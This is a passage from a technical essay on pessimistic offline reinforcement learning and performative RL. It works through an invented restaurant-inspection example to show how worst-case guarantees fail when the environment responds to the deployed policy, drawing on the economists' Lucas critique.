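Both designs so far assume that the environment has states the agent can observe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop this assumption. Their agent keeps a list of world models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a starting probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. With β = 0.95, the agent ignores models whose combined probability is less than 5 per cent.

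An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

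Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any event E that the models are able to detect, and let μ be the true world. Now consider a copy of μ in which all rewards stop for ever once E occurs. The copy fits the data exactly as well as μ until that moment, so no amount of experience without E can make it less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor act. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

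1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the probability the agent initially gave to the true world, and c_E is the copy's initial probability divided by w(μ). This can require extreme caution. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is 0.01, then 1 − β has to be one in ten billion for the bound to reach 99 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of actions by the mentor beforehand would make w(μ) much larger in practice. The agent remains an idealisation, since nobody could run it with a rich set of models.

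### A guarantee in two lines

All three designs rely on the same short argument. Let P* be the true kernel, and suppose that it belongs to U. For any policy π:

1. By the definition of a minimum, min_{P∈U} V^π(P) ≤ V^π(P) for every P in U.
2. P* is in U, so min_{P∈U} V^π(P) ≤ V^π(P*).

The policy's real value is therefore at least its worst-case value. In pessimistic value iteration, the assumption corresponding to "P* is in U" is that no estimate is wrong by more than Γ, so subtracting Γ puts every estimate at or below the true value. Cohen and Hutter's agent always includes the true world among the models it considers if that world's current probability is at least 1 − β, because the models it leaves out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β.

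A second guarantee follows from the first. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, so that policy's real value is at least the worst-case value of the behaviour policy. With plenty of data, this lower bound is close to what the behaviour policy earned. An organisation can therefore expect a pessimistic agent to do little harm, even if it brings no improvement.

The true kernel has to be in the set, and statistical methods can usually ensure this. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a known limit on how far the true kernel lies from the estimated one, and includes every kernel within that limit. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, builds the set from a sample and proves that the worst-case cost is, with high probability, at least as high as the real cost. In one of his examples, an agent needs the margin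 because the cost calculated from the sample average alone fails as an upper limit at high levels of confidence, however large the sample.

### Replacing P with P_π

In a reactive environment there is no single true kernel. Let b be the behaviour policy and π the deployed policy. The agent's data come from P_b, and its rewards after deployment come from P_π. The two-line argument is still valid, but its premise has changed:

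- The data give the agent good reason to believe that P_b is in U.
- The guarantee for π requires P_π to be in U.

If the environment does not depend on the policy, P_b and P_π are the same kernel and the gap disappears. Jin and colleagues make this an explicit assumption called compliance, which requires the rewards and next states in the data to come from the same decision process in which the agent will be judged. They describe the assumption as minimal, and in one respect it is very weak, because whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even to mislead the agent. But those choices must not change what an action does. A reactive environment violates this condition because how people chose actions partly determines the results.

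In a robust Markov decision process, nature picks the kernel after seeing the policy, so the kernel can already depend on the policy. But this protects the agent only against responses that stay inside U, and the agent set the width of U according to how much data it had, which is unrelated to how strongly people react.

Methods that don't use a model of the environment have the same problem. Jiang and Xie describe importance sampling, which estimates the value of a new policy by giving more weight to past sequences of actions that the new policy would be more likely to take than the old one. The estimate is unbiased only if the same actions would have the same results under the new policy.

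### How far the guarantee can fall

The damage depends on how far P_π lies outside the set. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a student succeeds with probability 0.60 under one kernel and 0.55 under another, the distance is 0.05. Suppose that U contains some kernel that is within δ of P_π for every state and action, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

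V^π(P_π) ≥ min_{P∈U} V^π(P) − γδ/(1 − γ)²

The last term comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result about the error of an imperfect model. At each step, the wrong kernel sends at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong states. No state has a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is the value of receiving a reward of 1 for ever. An error at one step therefore changes the value by at most γδ/(1 − γ). Summing these errors over all steps, with discounting, multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

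Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates large errors. It allows a fresh share δ of the probability to go wrong at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two distributions still have in common instead, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. When the kernels agree on rewards, the largest possible loss is

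1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For γ = 0.9, a policy can be worth at most 10, and the two formulas give:

| Distance δ | Loss by the standard bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 4.50 | 3.10 |
| 0.10 | 9.00 | 4.74 |
| 0.20 | 18.00 | 6.43 |

Lobel and Parr's example with the largest possible loss has only two states, and a magazine subscription has the same structure. In the publisher's records, a subscriber pays 1 every month and never cancels, so with γ = 0.9 a subscription is worth 10. If a new policy leads 5 per cent of the remaining subscribers to cancel each month, a subscription is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.9. Small changes matter more to an agent that looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and a distance of 0.01 can reduce it by almost half.

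*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how an agent learns its model rather than tighten the analysis of the errors. An agent would need to know δ to use the formula, but it cannot determine δ from the behaviour policy's data alone.

Ramani's analysis divides the loss in a similar way. He considers an agent that collects its sample under one set of conditions and then works under another, as a robot might. The statistical part of its loss typically vanishes as the sample grows, but the part due to the mismatch between the two sets of conditions does not.

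### An inspector who stops inspecting

An invented example shows how large the mismatch can be. An inspector handles a stream of cases, such as restaurants that may break hygiene rules. An inspection costs 1 and prevents any further cost. If the inspector skips a case and there is a violation, it costs 10, and the inspector eventually hears about it. Restaurant owners do not know who is next, but they have a good idea of the share p of cases that the inspector checks. The more likely an inspection, the fewer of them break the rules:

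v(p) = 0.6 × 12^(−2p)

The average cost per case is then

C(p) = p + 10(1 − p)v(p)

So far the inspector has checked half of all cases, chosen at random. The violation rate is 0.6/12, or 5 per cent, and the average cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The records cover 10,000 cases. Of the 5,000 that the inspector did not check, 250 had violations.

A pessimistic agent now uses these records to choose a policy. It knows that an inspection costs 1, and it estimates the cost of skipping a case at 10 × 0.05, or 0.50. To allow for error, it takes the upper end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, about 5.6 per cent, so skipping seems to cost at most 0.56. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher limit of 0.69, but this is still well below the cost of an inspection, so the agent stops inspecting altogether.

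Owners notice, and violations rise to 60 per cent. The average cost becomes 6, more than ten times the agent's worst case and eight times the old policy's 0.75. The best policy would have been to inspect slightly more than before, at p ≈ 0.59, where the violation rate is about 3.3 per cent and the average cost about 0.72.

The distance formula accounts for the whole difference. Because each case is a separate decision, the guarantee can fall by at most the distance times the largest cost. The real violation rate of 0.60 is 0.544 above the highest rate in the set, and 0.56 + 10 × 0.544 = 6.

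### Coverage and the amount of data

Poor coverage did not cause this mistake. The deployed policy skips every case, and skipped cases make up half the data, so Jiang and Xie's coverage ratio is only 2. No policy could have a higher ratio with these records. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises organisations to estimate coverage before they deploy a policy learned from old data, and to hold off if coverage is poor. That is sensible advice for thin data, but this policy would pass that check easily. The penalty for skipping a case was 0.06, because it depends only on how many skipped cases the agent had seen. It would have had to be 5.5 to cover the real change in cost.

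As with the course's reminders, more data would have made the agent more confident but no safer. If 5 per cent of skipped cases have violations whatever the size of the sample, the same calculation gives:

| Skipped cases in the data | Upper limit on violations | Worst-case cost of skipping | Agent's choice | Real cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.5% | 1.05 | Inspect all | 1 |
| 500 | 6.9% | 0.69 | Inspect none | 6 |
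| 5,000 | 5.6% | 0.56 | Inspect none | 6 |
| 500,000 | 5.1% | 0.51 | Inspect none | 6 |

The agent with the fewest records does best here, since it cannot rule out that skipping costs more than an inspection. This is partly luck, because a small sample makes the set wide enough to include some environments that other policies would bring about. Sample size also matters when the policy changes only slightly. If the inspector checks 45 per cent of cases, the violation rate is 6.4 per cent, which is below the upper limit from 500 cases but above the limit from 5,000. As the data accumulate, the set shrinks around the violation rate under the old policy, and the guarantee stops covering even modest changes.

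An agent could deliberately widen the set to allow for a violation rate of up to 60 per cent. Skipping a case could then cost 6, so the agent would inspect every case at a cost of 1. This avoids the disaster but is still worse than the old policy. No single range of violation rates, applied to every policy alike, would lead the agent to the best policy. If v_max is the highest rate in the range, the worst-case cost is p + 10(1 − p)v_max. This is linear in p, so the minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The agent inspects nobody if v_max is below 10 per cent and everybody if it is above. For the same reason, an agent that retrained after violations had reached 60 per cent would switch from inspecting nobody to inspecting everybody. To prefer p = 0.59, the agent needs a model in which the violation rate depends on p.

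Keeping the new policy close to the old one offers some protection. An agent that may change p by at most 0.05 would choose 0.45, which is still a move in the wrong direction, but the real cost would rise only from 0.75 to about 0.80. Jin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method does not restrict how far the agent may move from the behaviour policy. That is reasonable when the environment does not react, because a restriction would only prevent improvements. When it does react, the distance between the policies may matter more than the number of records.

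### One point of the response map

The response map is the function that takes each policy to the environment it brings about. In the inspection example, it is the curve v(p). Records from one behaviour policy reveal one point on it, here v(0.5) = 5 per cent, just as data from one regime reveal Lucas's θ(λ) at a single value of λ. Many curves pass through that point:

| Violation rate | Cost if the inspector stops | Best share to inspect | Cost at the best share |
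|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at every p | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 × (1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 × 12^(−2p) | 6.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On the flat curve, violations are accidents that inspection cannot deter, and the agent is right to stop. On the straight line, the old policy was already the best one. All three curves predict the same records at p = 0.5, so a larger sample cannot distinguish them. The agent chose the flat curve without evidence because its model did not include p. A second behaviour policy with p = 0.4 would help, because the three curves then give violation rates of 5, 6 and 8.2 per cent, and a few thousand skipped cases would usually be enough to distinguish them. Field trials of inspection have examined how steep such curves are in reality.

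Cohen and Hutter's agent might avoid the mistake because its world models can depend on the whole history. They warn that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe in the same state. A model in which violations rise after a long run without inspections fits the old records as well as a model with a fixed violation rate. The safety result also applies to the decision to stop inspecting. If a mentor inspects half of all cases at random, a run of 100 cases without an inspection will practically never occur, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to complete one.

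This protection requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. World models that depend on past actions can describe owners who notice that inspections have stopped, but they generally cannot describe owners who learn of the new policy before the agent has acted on it, unless the recorded history includes the news. Steier lists as an open problem offline learning with a set of models that excludes the true environment, and existing guarantees offer little assurance in that case.

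The safety result may also allow gradual change. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, when heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5. They prove that the agent's choices will lean towards heads in the long run, however high β is. An observer will eventually be 99 per cent certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone. The result rules out only the agent taking the action that first makes the observer this certain, and the mentor may still take it. An agent that saves money by skipping inspections might reduce them just as gradually, while restaurant owners adjust to each new inspection rate.

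## Models in which the environment responds to the policy

The agent in the inspection example went wrong because its model left out the effect of inspections on violations. Machine learning researchers have studied models that include such effects since 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a side road after a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the side road becomes congested and is no longer the fastest route.

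In this framework, θ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The function D is the response map, which this literature calls the distribution map. In the basic version, the distribution depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the idea to agents that make a series of decisions. A policy π brings about an environment M(π), which consists of a transition kernel P_π and a reward function r_π. V^π(M(π′)) is the value of following π in the environment that π′ brings about.

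### Stable and optimal policies

A performatively stable policy π_S is the best choice in the environment that it brings about itself:

V^{π_S}(M(π_S)) ≥ V^π(M(π_S)) for every π

A performatively optimal policy π_O is the best choice when every policy is judged in its own environment:

V^{π_O}(M(π_O)) ≥ V^π(M(π)) for every π

An optimal policy therefore performs at least as well as any stable one, though it is harder to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an analyst can check whether a model is stable by looking only at the data it brings about, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how all other models would perform on the data that each would bring about.

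As before, an inspector who takes the violation rate as given will inspect either nobody or everybody unless the rate is exactly 10 per cent. At that rate a skipped case costs 1 on average, the same as an inspection, so the inspector is willing to inspect any share of cases. The stable share therefore solves v(p) = 0.1, which gives p ≈ 0.36. The average cost is then 1.00, against 0.75 under the old policy.

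The table compares each policy's real cost with the lowest cost that seems possible if the violation rate does not change. The difference is the stability gap.

| Share inspected | Violation rate | Real cost | Lowest cost if the rate stayed the same | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.36 (stable) | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 (old policy) | 5% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
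| 0.59 (optimal) | 3.3% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The optimal policy has a larger gap than the old one. The stable policy has no gap but costs more than either. At the optimal share, a skipped case costs only 0.33, so most inspections look like a waste of money, even though they keep that cost low.

### Repeated retraining

The inspector cannot find a stable policy by repeatedly deploying one, collecting data from the environment it brings about, and switching to the best policy for those data. Even an agent that learned the exact violation rate every time would alternate between inspecting nobody, at a cost of 6, and everybody, at a cost of 1.

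Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the environment is not too sensitive and the agent pays a penalty for extreme policies. Let d(s,a) be the discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of a state and an action. The environment is sensitive to degree (ε_r, ε_p) if a change in d changes the rewards by at most ε_r times as much, and the kernel by at most ε_p times as much. The agent maximises its reward minus (λ/2) Σ d(s,a)², which encourages it to spread its time over many pairs. With S states, the policies converge to one that is stable for the penalised problem if

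λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

The inspection example shows what the penalty does. If the inspector adds (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²) to the cost, the best share for a given violation rate is 1/2 + (10v − 1)/(2λ), or the nearest end of the range if this falls outside 0 to 1. Starting from the old policy, and again assuming that the agent learns v exactly in each round, retraining leads to these results:

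| Penalty λ | Share inspected in the long run | Real cost per case, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | alternates between 0 and 1 | 6.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | alternates between 0.02 and 1 | 5.32 and 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

A penalty of 2 is enough to stop the alternation, but the agent has still not learned that inspections deter violations. It stays near one half because the penalty favours one half, which happens to be a good share here. The first round of retraining with λ = 2 also raises the cost from 0.75 to 0.96, and no later round brings it back to 0.75. The theorem establishes where the policies end up and how quickly, but does not bound their costs along the way.

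For 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.001, the condition requires λ to exceed about 190,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the agent would ignore the reward almost entirely and spread its time as evenly as it could. Much smaller penalties were enough in Mandal and colleagues' grid-world simulations. They also prove that the policy reached by retraining comes close to the optimal one as the sensitivity approaches zero. Retraining is therefore safest when the environment hardly responds to the policy, which is also when the Lucas critique matters least.

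### Dropping the sensitivity condition

People do not always respond smoothly. If many restaurant owners start breaking the rules at the same inspection rate, a tiny change in that rate can have a large effect, which no small ε describes. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks what retraining can achieve without assuming a small ε. The learner may use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

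The global stability gap of a mixture is the extra value that the best single alternative policy would achieve, on average, in the environments the mixture produces. The local gap makes the same comparison between actions in each state, but weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so it does not account for the different states an alternative policy might reach. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change looks like an improvement in the current environment.

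Mandal's algorithm for closing the local gap is a version of Hedge, a standard method of online learning. After each round it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η w(s) Q(s,a)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, w(s) is the share of time spent in s, and η sets the size of the steps. With A actions and T rounds, the mixture of all policies deployed so far satisfies

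local gap ≤ √(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)²

This holds for any response map, including one with sudden jumps. With 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, a policy can be worth at most 10, and it takes about 35,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 1. Each round deploys another policy, and the environment has to respond to it before the next round can start.

The result also allows the policies to get worse. Hedge starts by giving every action the same probability, which is the old policy in the inspection example. Skipping a case then appears to have a lower cost than inspecting it, so the share inspected falls. If the steps are small, it falls gradually from 0.5 to 0.36. As it does, the stability gap shrinks from 0.25 to zero, but the cost rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

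When an agent makes a series of decisions, its policy may have no local gap but still have a global one. In Mandal's example, the agent has to survive a chain of stages, here two. In environment A, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 succeeds half of the time. In environment B, the success rates are reversed. The policy brings about whichever environment is worse for it. Suppose the agent mixes two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions at each stage, one slightly favouring action 1 and the other action 2, so that it meets A and B equally often. It survives both stages with probability about 0.75², or 0.56. At any single stage neither action is better on average, so the local gap is practically zero. But an agent that always took action 1 in these same environments would survive with certainty in A and with probability 0.25 in B, or 0.625 on average. Mandal proves that no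 mixture removes the global gap in this example.

To bound the global gap, Mandal assumes that all the kernels P_π lie within some distance ε_P of a single reference kernel. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total-variation distance. The kernel may jump anywhere within this range. A slightly different version of Hedge then achieves

global gap ≤ √(ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)² + γε_P / (1 − γ)³

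More rounds do not reduce the last term. When γ = 0.9, this term is 0.9 for ε_P = 0.001 and 9 for ε_P = 0.01, out of a possible 10. The bound is therefore useful only if the policy has very little effect on the kernel.

Mandal's proof gives a floor of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.011 for ε_P = 0.01, but only for learners that observe a limited number of trajectories. With 20 actions the limit is about 8,300. This result is weaker than Mandal's claim that a floor of this kind is unavoidable. The two-stage chain does give a floor that no amount of data can remove, but it is only about 0.00005 for the same ε_P and γ. How much of the global gap a learner with unlimited data could close is still unclear.

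### Uncertainty sets around the response map

A learner can follow these retraining methods without ever knowing what its next policy will cost. To restore a worst-case guarantee, the agent can apply pessimism to the response map itself. Let U now be a set of response maps instead of a set of kernels. The agent solves

max_π min_{M∈U} V^π(M(π))

If the true map is in U, the policy's real value is at least its worst-case value, by the same two-line argument used for ordinary pessimistic agents.

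*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) develops this approach for predictive models. The analyst starts with a best guess at the response map. The uncertainty set contains every map whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the guess is at most ρ for all θ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The inspection example can use a simpler set, in which the true violation rate is at most 1.5 times the guess at every p. All three guesses below agree with the old record of 5 per cent at p = 0.5:

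| Guess at the response map | Share the agent inspects | Worst-case cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at every p | 0 | 0.75 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 × (1 − p) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 × 8^(−2p) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

With the curved guess, the true map lies inside the set, and the agent improves slightly on the old policy. With the straight line, the true map lies far outside the set at p = 0, where violations are 60 per cent and the set allows for at most 15. The guarantee still holds for the agent's chosen policy, p = 0.67, because the set contains the true rate there. Xue and Sun note that coverage at the chosen decision is enough. With the flat guess, the agent repeats the original mistake, even with a margin of 50 per cent.

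So the agent needs a reasonable idea of the shape of the response and of how wrong that idea could be. Data from one policy provide neither. Xue and Sun show this for the case where deploying a model θ shifts the data by Aθ, for an unknown matrix A. The data reveal A only along directions in which the deployed models differed, so with a single model A could be anything. In one of their experiments on credit scoring, data from three models show how borrowers adjust two of nine features, but not how they adjust the other seven.

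Xue and Sun suggest two ways to choose the radius. The analyst can list the response maps that seem possible and make the set just wide enough to cover them, or tune the radius on a small sample from the environment where the model will be used. Listing the maps requires outside knowledge, and the sample has to reflect the new response, so the analyst may have to deploy something before collecting it.

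Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, combine an uncertainty set with repeated retraining. In each round, they centre the set on the distribution that the previous decision produced, then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. For some losses and sets, this amounts to penalising large parameters. As with λ, the penalty helps retraining converge, but only if the environment's sensitivity is below a limit. In their credit-scoring simulations, the robust version converged faster than ordinary retraining, but it also diverged when borrowers responded strongly enough. They prove that the worst-case loss of the stable decision exceeds that of the optimal one by at most an amount proportional to the square of the sensitivity.

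This method does not protect the agent while it retrains, because each set is built around the environment that followed the last decision, and the next decision may change that environment. An inspector who saw 5 per cent of violations and allowed for 7.5 would still stop inspecting, since inspections only become worthwhile at 10 per cent. Pessimism does improve the stable policy in this case. With the same margin, the stable share rises from 0.36 to 0.44, and its cost falls from 1.00 to 0.81.

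Both methods deal with single decisions, not with a transition kernel that changes with the policy. The related work in Mandal (2026) includes a method for retraining on corrupted feedback, but no agent that plans against the worst case over a set of policy-dependent kernels. One paper's list is weak evidence that nobody has built such an agent. The formula above would apply to such an agent unchanged, and the difficulty would again be choosing U.

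### Modelling the people who respond

An analyst can derive the response map from the decisions of the people involved, as Lucas and Sargent recommended, instead of guessing it. Suppose each restaurant owner would gain g by breaking the rules and pay a fine F if inspected, and so breaks them whenever g is greater than pF. The violation rate v(p) is then the share of owners for whom g/F exceeds p, so the distribution of g/F among owners determines the whole curve.

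The old record shows only that the ratio exceeds 0.5 for 5 per cent of owners. It does not show how the other 95 per cent are distributed below 0.5, so it cannot be used to predict how many of them would start breaking the rules at an inspection rate of 0.4 or 0.3. The model does allow one prediction that the record alone does not. If the city doubled the fine and inspected a quarter of cases, the expected fine pF would not change, so violations should stay at 5 per cent. The average cost would fall to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

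*Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of model with pessimism. A leader, such as a government that sets taxes, commits to a policy, and followers, such as companies, respond to it. The transition kernel is P(s'|s,a,b), where a is the leader's action and b is the followers' actions. Because the kernel includes b, it doesn't depend on the leader's policy, so data from an old policy remain valid for the new one.

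The algorithm adds a step to Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration. In each state, it computes how the followers would respond to each possible leader policy, then picks the best policy for the leader. If the data cover the path the leader and followers would take under the best policy, the shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

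To predict the response, Zhong and colleagues assume that the leader knows the followers' reward functions and that followers care only about their reward in the current step. The second assumption excludes, for example, an owner who worries about losing a licence next year. The main version of the method also assumes that followers choose the response the leader prefers when several are equally good for them, which is optimistic for an otherwise pessimistic agent. We can't fully check any of these assumptions with data from one policy, because followers with very different rewards may respond to that policy in the same way.

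Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, model a decision maker who need not know what people want. Each person has a private type, which the records omit, and chooses a hidden action that serves their own immediate interest. College applicants, for example, may retake a standardised test because a college requires a high score. Well-supported applicants might retake the test more often and also do better at college, in which case the records would exaggerate the value of a high score.

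Yu and colleagues correct for this by using the decision maker's own actions as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable influences the factor of interest but is unrelated to the hidden causes. If a college has changed its required score for reasons unrelated to who was applying, the analyst can compare results under different requirements and separate the effect of the score from that of the applicants' type. The algorithm then plans pessimistically over the models consistent with the data.

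In their formal model, people respond to the decision maker's current action, not to the whole policy. Averaged over the private types, the next state therefore depends only on the current state and action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. To apply the method to the inspector, an analyst would have to treat the announced inspection rate as the action. The old records would then contain only one action, a rate of 0.5. The problem would become missing data about other rates instead of changed consequences, and pessimism can handle missing data. A pessimistic agent would probably keep the old rate, and to do better it would need records from a time when the rate varied.

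### Policies that fit their own data

A learner that keeps retraining on its own data may settle on a policy that is optimal under its model, while the model correctly predicts everything the learner observes under that policy. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The learner then has no reason to change either the model or the policy, but the policy may still be poor.

Retraining can settle on a policy that is not performatively stable if the model is wrong about actions the agent no longer takes. Once retraining has led the inspector's agent to inspect every case, its new records contain no skipped cases. A pessimistic agent must then assume that skipping a case is still very costly, so it keeps inspecting everything at a cost of 1. The violation rate has actually fallen to 0.4 per cent, and an agent that knew this would stop inspecting, but this agent cannot learn it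 from its data. Mandal and colleagues rule out this situation by assuming that the data from each deployed policy cover the best policy for the new environment. They point out that every round of retraining is an offline learning problem in which the policy just deployed is the behaviour policy.

Occasional experiments would correct the mistaken belief but not the underlying problem. If the agent skipped one inspection in a hundred at random, it would eventually learn that almost nobody breaks the rules. It would then stop inspecting again, and the cost would return to 6.

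A policy can also be poor when the model is right about every action. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability q, action a pays 1/2 − εq and action b pays 1/2 + εq, for some small positive ε. An agent that always takes b receives 1/2 per step. Even if it knows that a would also pay 1/2 in the current environment, it has no reason to switch, so its policy is stable. But if it took action a with probability 1/4, it would receive 1/2 + ε/8 per step on average. Using a makes b more valuable, but an agent that never uses a cannot observe this effect. The agent would not keep the better policy even if it started there, because b would pay ε/2 more than a per step and the agent would drop a.

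A learner can find the better policy only by comparing whole policies, each in the environment it brings about. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, deploy slightly different policies and use the results to estimate which direction of change raises the value. They prove that their algorithm comes close to the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that a penalty similar to λ is large relative to the response.

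For the inspector, this would mean trying inspection rates on either side of one half. The average cost is 0.80 at a rate of 0.45 and 0.73 at 0.55, so the comparison correctly favors the higher rate. The inspector would need about 3,400 cases at each rate for the difference to be twice its standard error. Trying rates of 0.49 and 0.51 would be safer but would require almost 90,000 cases each. The inspector can start counting cases only after owners have noticed the new rate, because until then they are still responding to the old one.

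## What carries over from economics to pessimistic agents, and what does not

An inspector whose records show few violations is in much the same position as a government whose Phillips curve fits well. The table lists the corresponding parts of the two problems.

| Economic policy | Offline learning |
|---|---|
| Econometrician | Learner |
| Old regime, with rule λ | Behaviour policy b |
| Proposed rule | Deployed policy π |
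| Behavioural parameters θ(λ) | Response map, which takes π to P_π |
| Fitted equation with its standard errors | Uncertainty set |
| Tastes and technology | Whatever determines how the environment responds |
| Rational expectations | No general counterpart |

The comparison is weakest for rational expectations, because that is a theory about people and a learner's environment may include bacteria as well as drivers. The roles also differ slightly, because a government may ignore its econometricians, whereas a learner's estimates directly determine its policy. Any systematic error in those estimates therefore becomes part of a rule that people can notice.

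### Fit and error bars

A good fit under the old policy is no evidence about the new one. Two response maps that agree about the behaviour policy, like the inspector's curves, give the old records the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the data therefore leave the odds between two such maps, M₁ and M₂, unchanged:

P(M₁ | data) / P(M₂ | data) = P(M₁) / P(M₂)

If the inspector's agent initially assigns "inspections deter nobody" twice the probability of the true curve v(p), it will still do so after a million cases.

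Testing the model on records kept out of training does not help, because those records also come from the old policy. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, makes the same criticism of how researchers test world models, programs that learn to predict an environment so that an agent can use the predictions to plan. Researchers usually test them on new data of the same kind as the training data, but a planner needs predictions for situations that nobody has yet created.

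Error bars have the same limitation. The inspector's total error is the sum of two parts:

estimate − v(π) = [estimate − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(π)]

A confidence interval describes only the first part, sampling error. The second part is the change between regimes, which is 55 percentage points if the inspector stops inspecting. This much of Lucas's argument applies unchanged to a pessimistic agent, because it depends on where the data came from and not on how cautiously anyone uses them.

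### Environments that ignore the policy

A learner's transition kernel P(s'|s,a) takes the action a as an input, just as the function F in the models that Lucas criticised took the current policy x_t, so this conditioning doesn't make the learner safer than an econometrician. Conditioning on the action is enough to avoid Lucas's problem only if nothing in the environment depends on what the agent will do later, or would do in other situations.

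Suppose an agent controls a reservoir. Tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release, whatever rule the agent uses. If the records include releases of many sizes at many water levels, they are as good for judging a new rule as for judging the old one. The Lucas critique does not apply here, or to much other physical control, such as steering a drone or heating a building. The only danger is that the new rule may lead to levels or releases that the data do not cover.

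Now suppose farmers downstream decide in spring whether to plant rice or wheat, based on how much water they expect in July. A new rule that saves water in dry summers leads some of them to plant wheat. A July release of the same size, from the same water level, then brings less benefit than we would predict from the records.

Xu separates these cases formally. Let x be the state, ε a random shock and π the rule that chooses the action. If the next state is G(x, π(x), ε) and G does not depend on the rule, a learner that has fitted G can substitute any other rule and still predict correctly. A learner that has fitted only the path from one state to the next cannot, because the old rule is built into what it fitted. Xu adds that the separation is exact only for quantities that the past has already determined, such as the reservoir's water level or a country's stock of machines. Forward-looking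 prices and plans depend on people's expectations about the whole future rule, so for them G changes with the rule.

But an environment can respond to a policy without anticipating anything. If doctors prescribe an antibiotic more freely, resistant bacteria become more common, and the same dose cures fewer patients. A kernel whose state includes the share of resistant bacteria would remain valid under the new policy. Most hospital records presumably omit that share, so a learner using them would make the same kind of error as the inspector.

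### Margins that absorb small responses

Lucas attacked comparisons of point predictions. A pessimistic agent has an easier task, because its guarantee holds as long as the new environment lies somewhere in its uncertainty set. For the inspector, this leaves some room to inspect less than half of all cases before the violation rate exceeds the agent's upper limit:

| Skipped cases in the data | Upper limit on violations | Lowest share of inspections at which the limit holds |
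|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.5% | 0.35 |
| 500 | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 5.6% | 0.48 |
| 500,000 | 5.1% | 0.498 |

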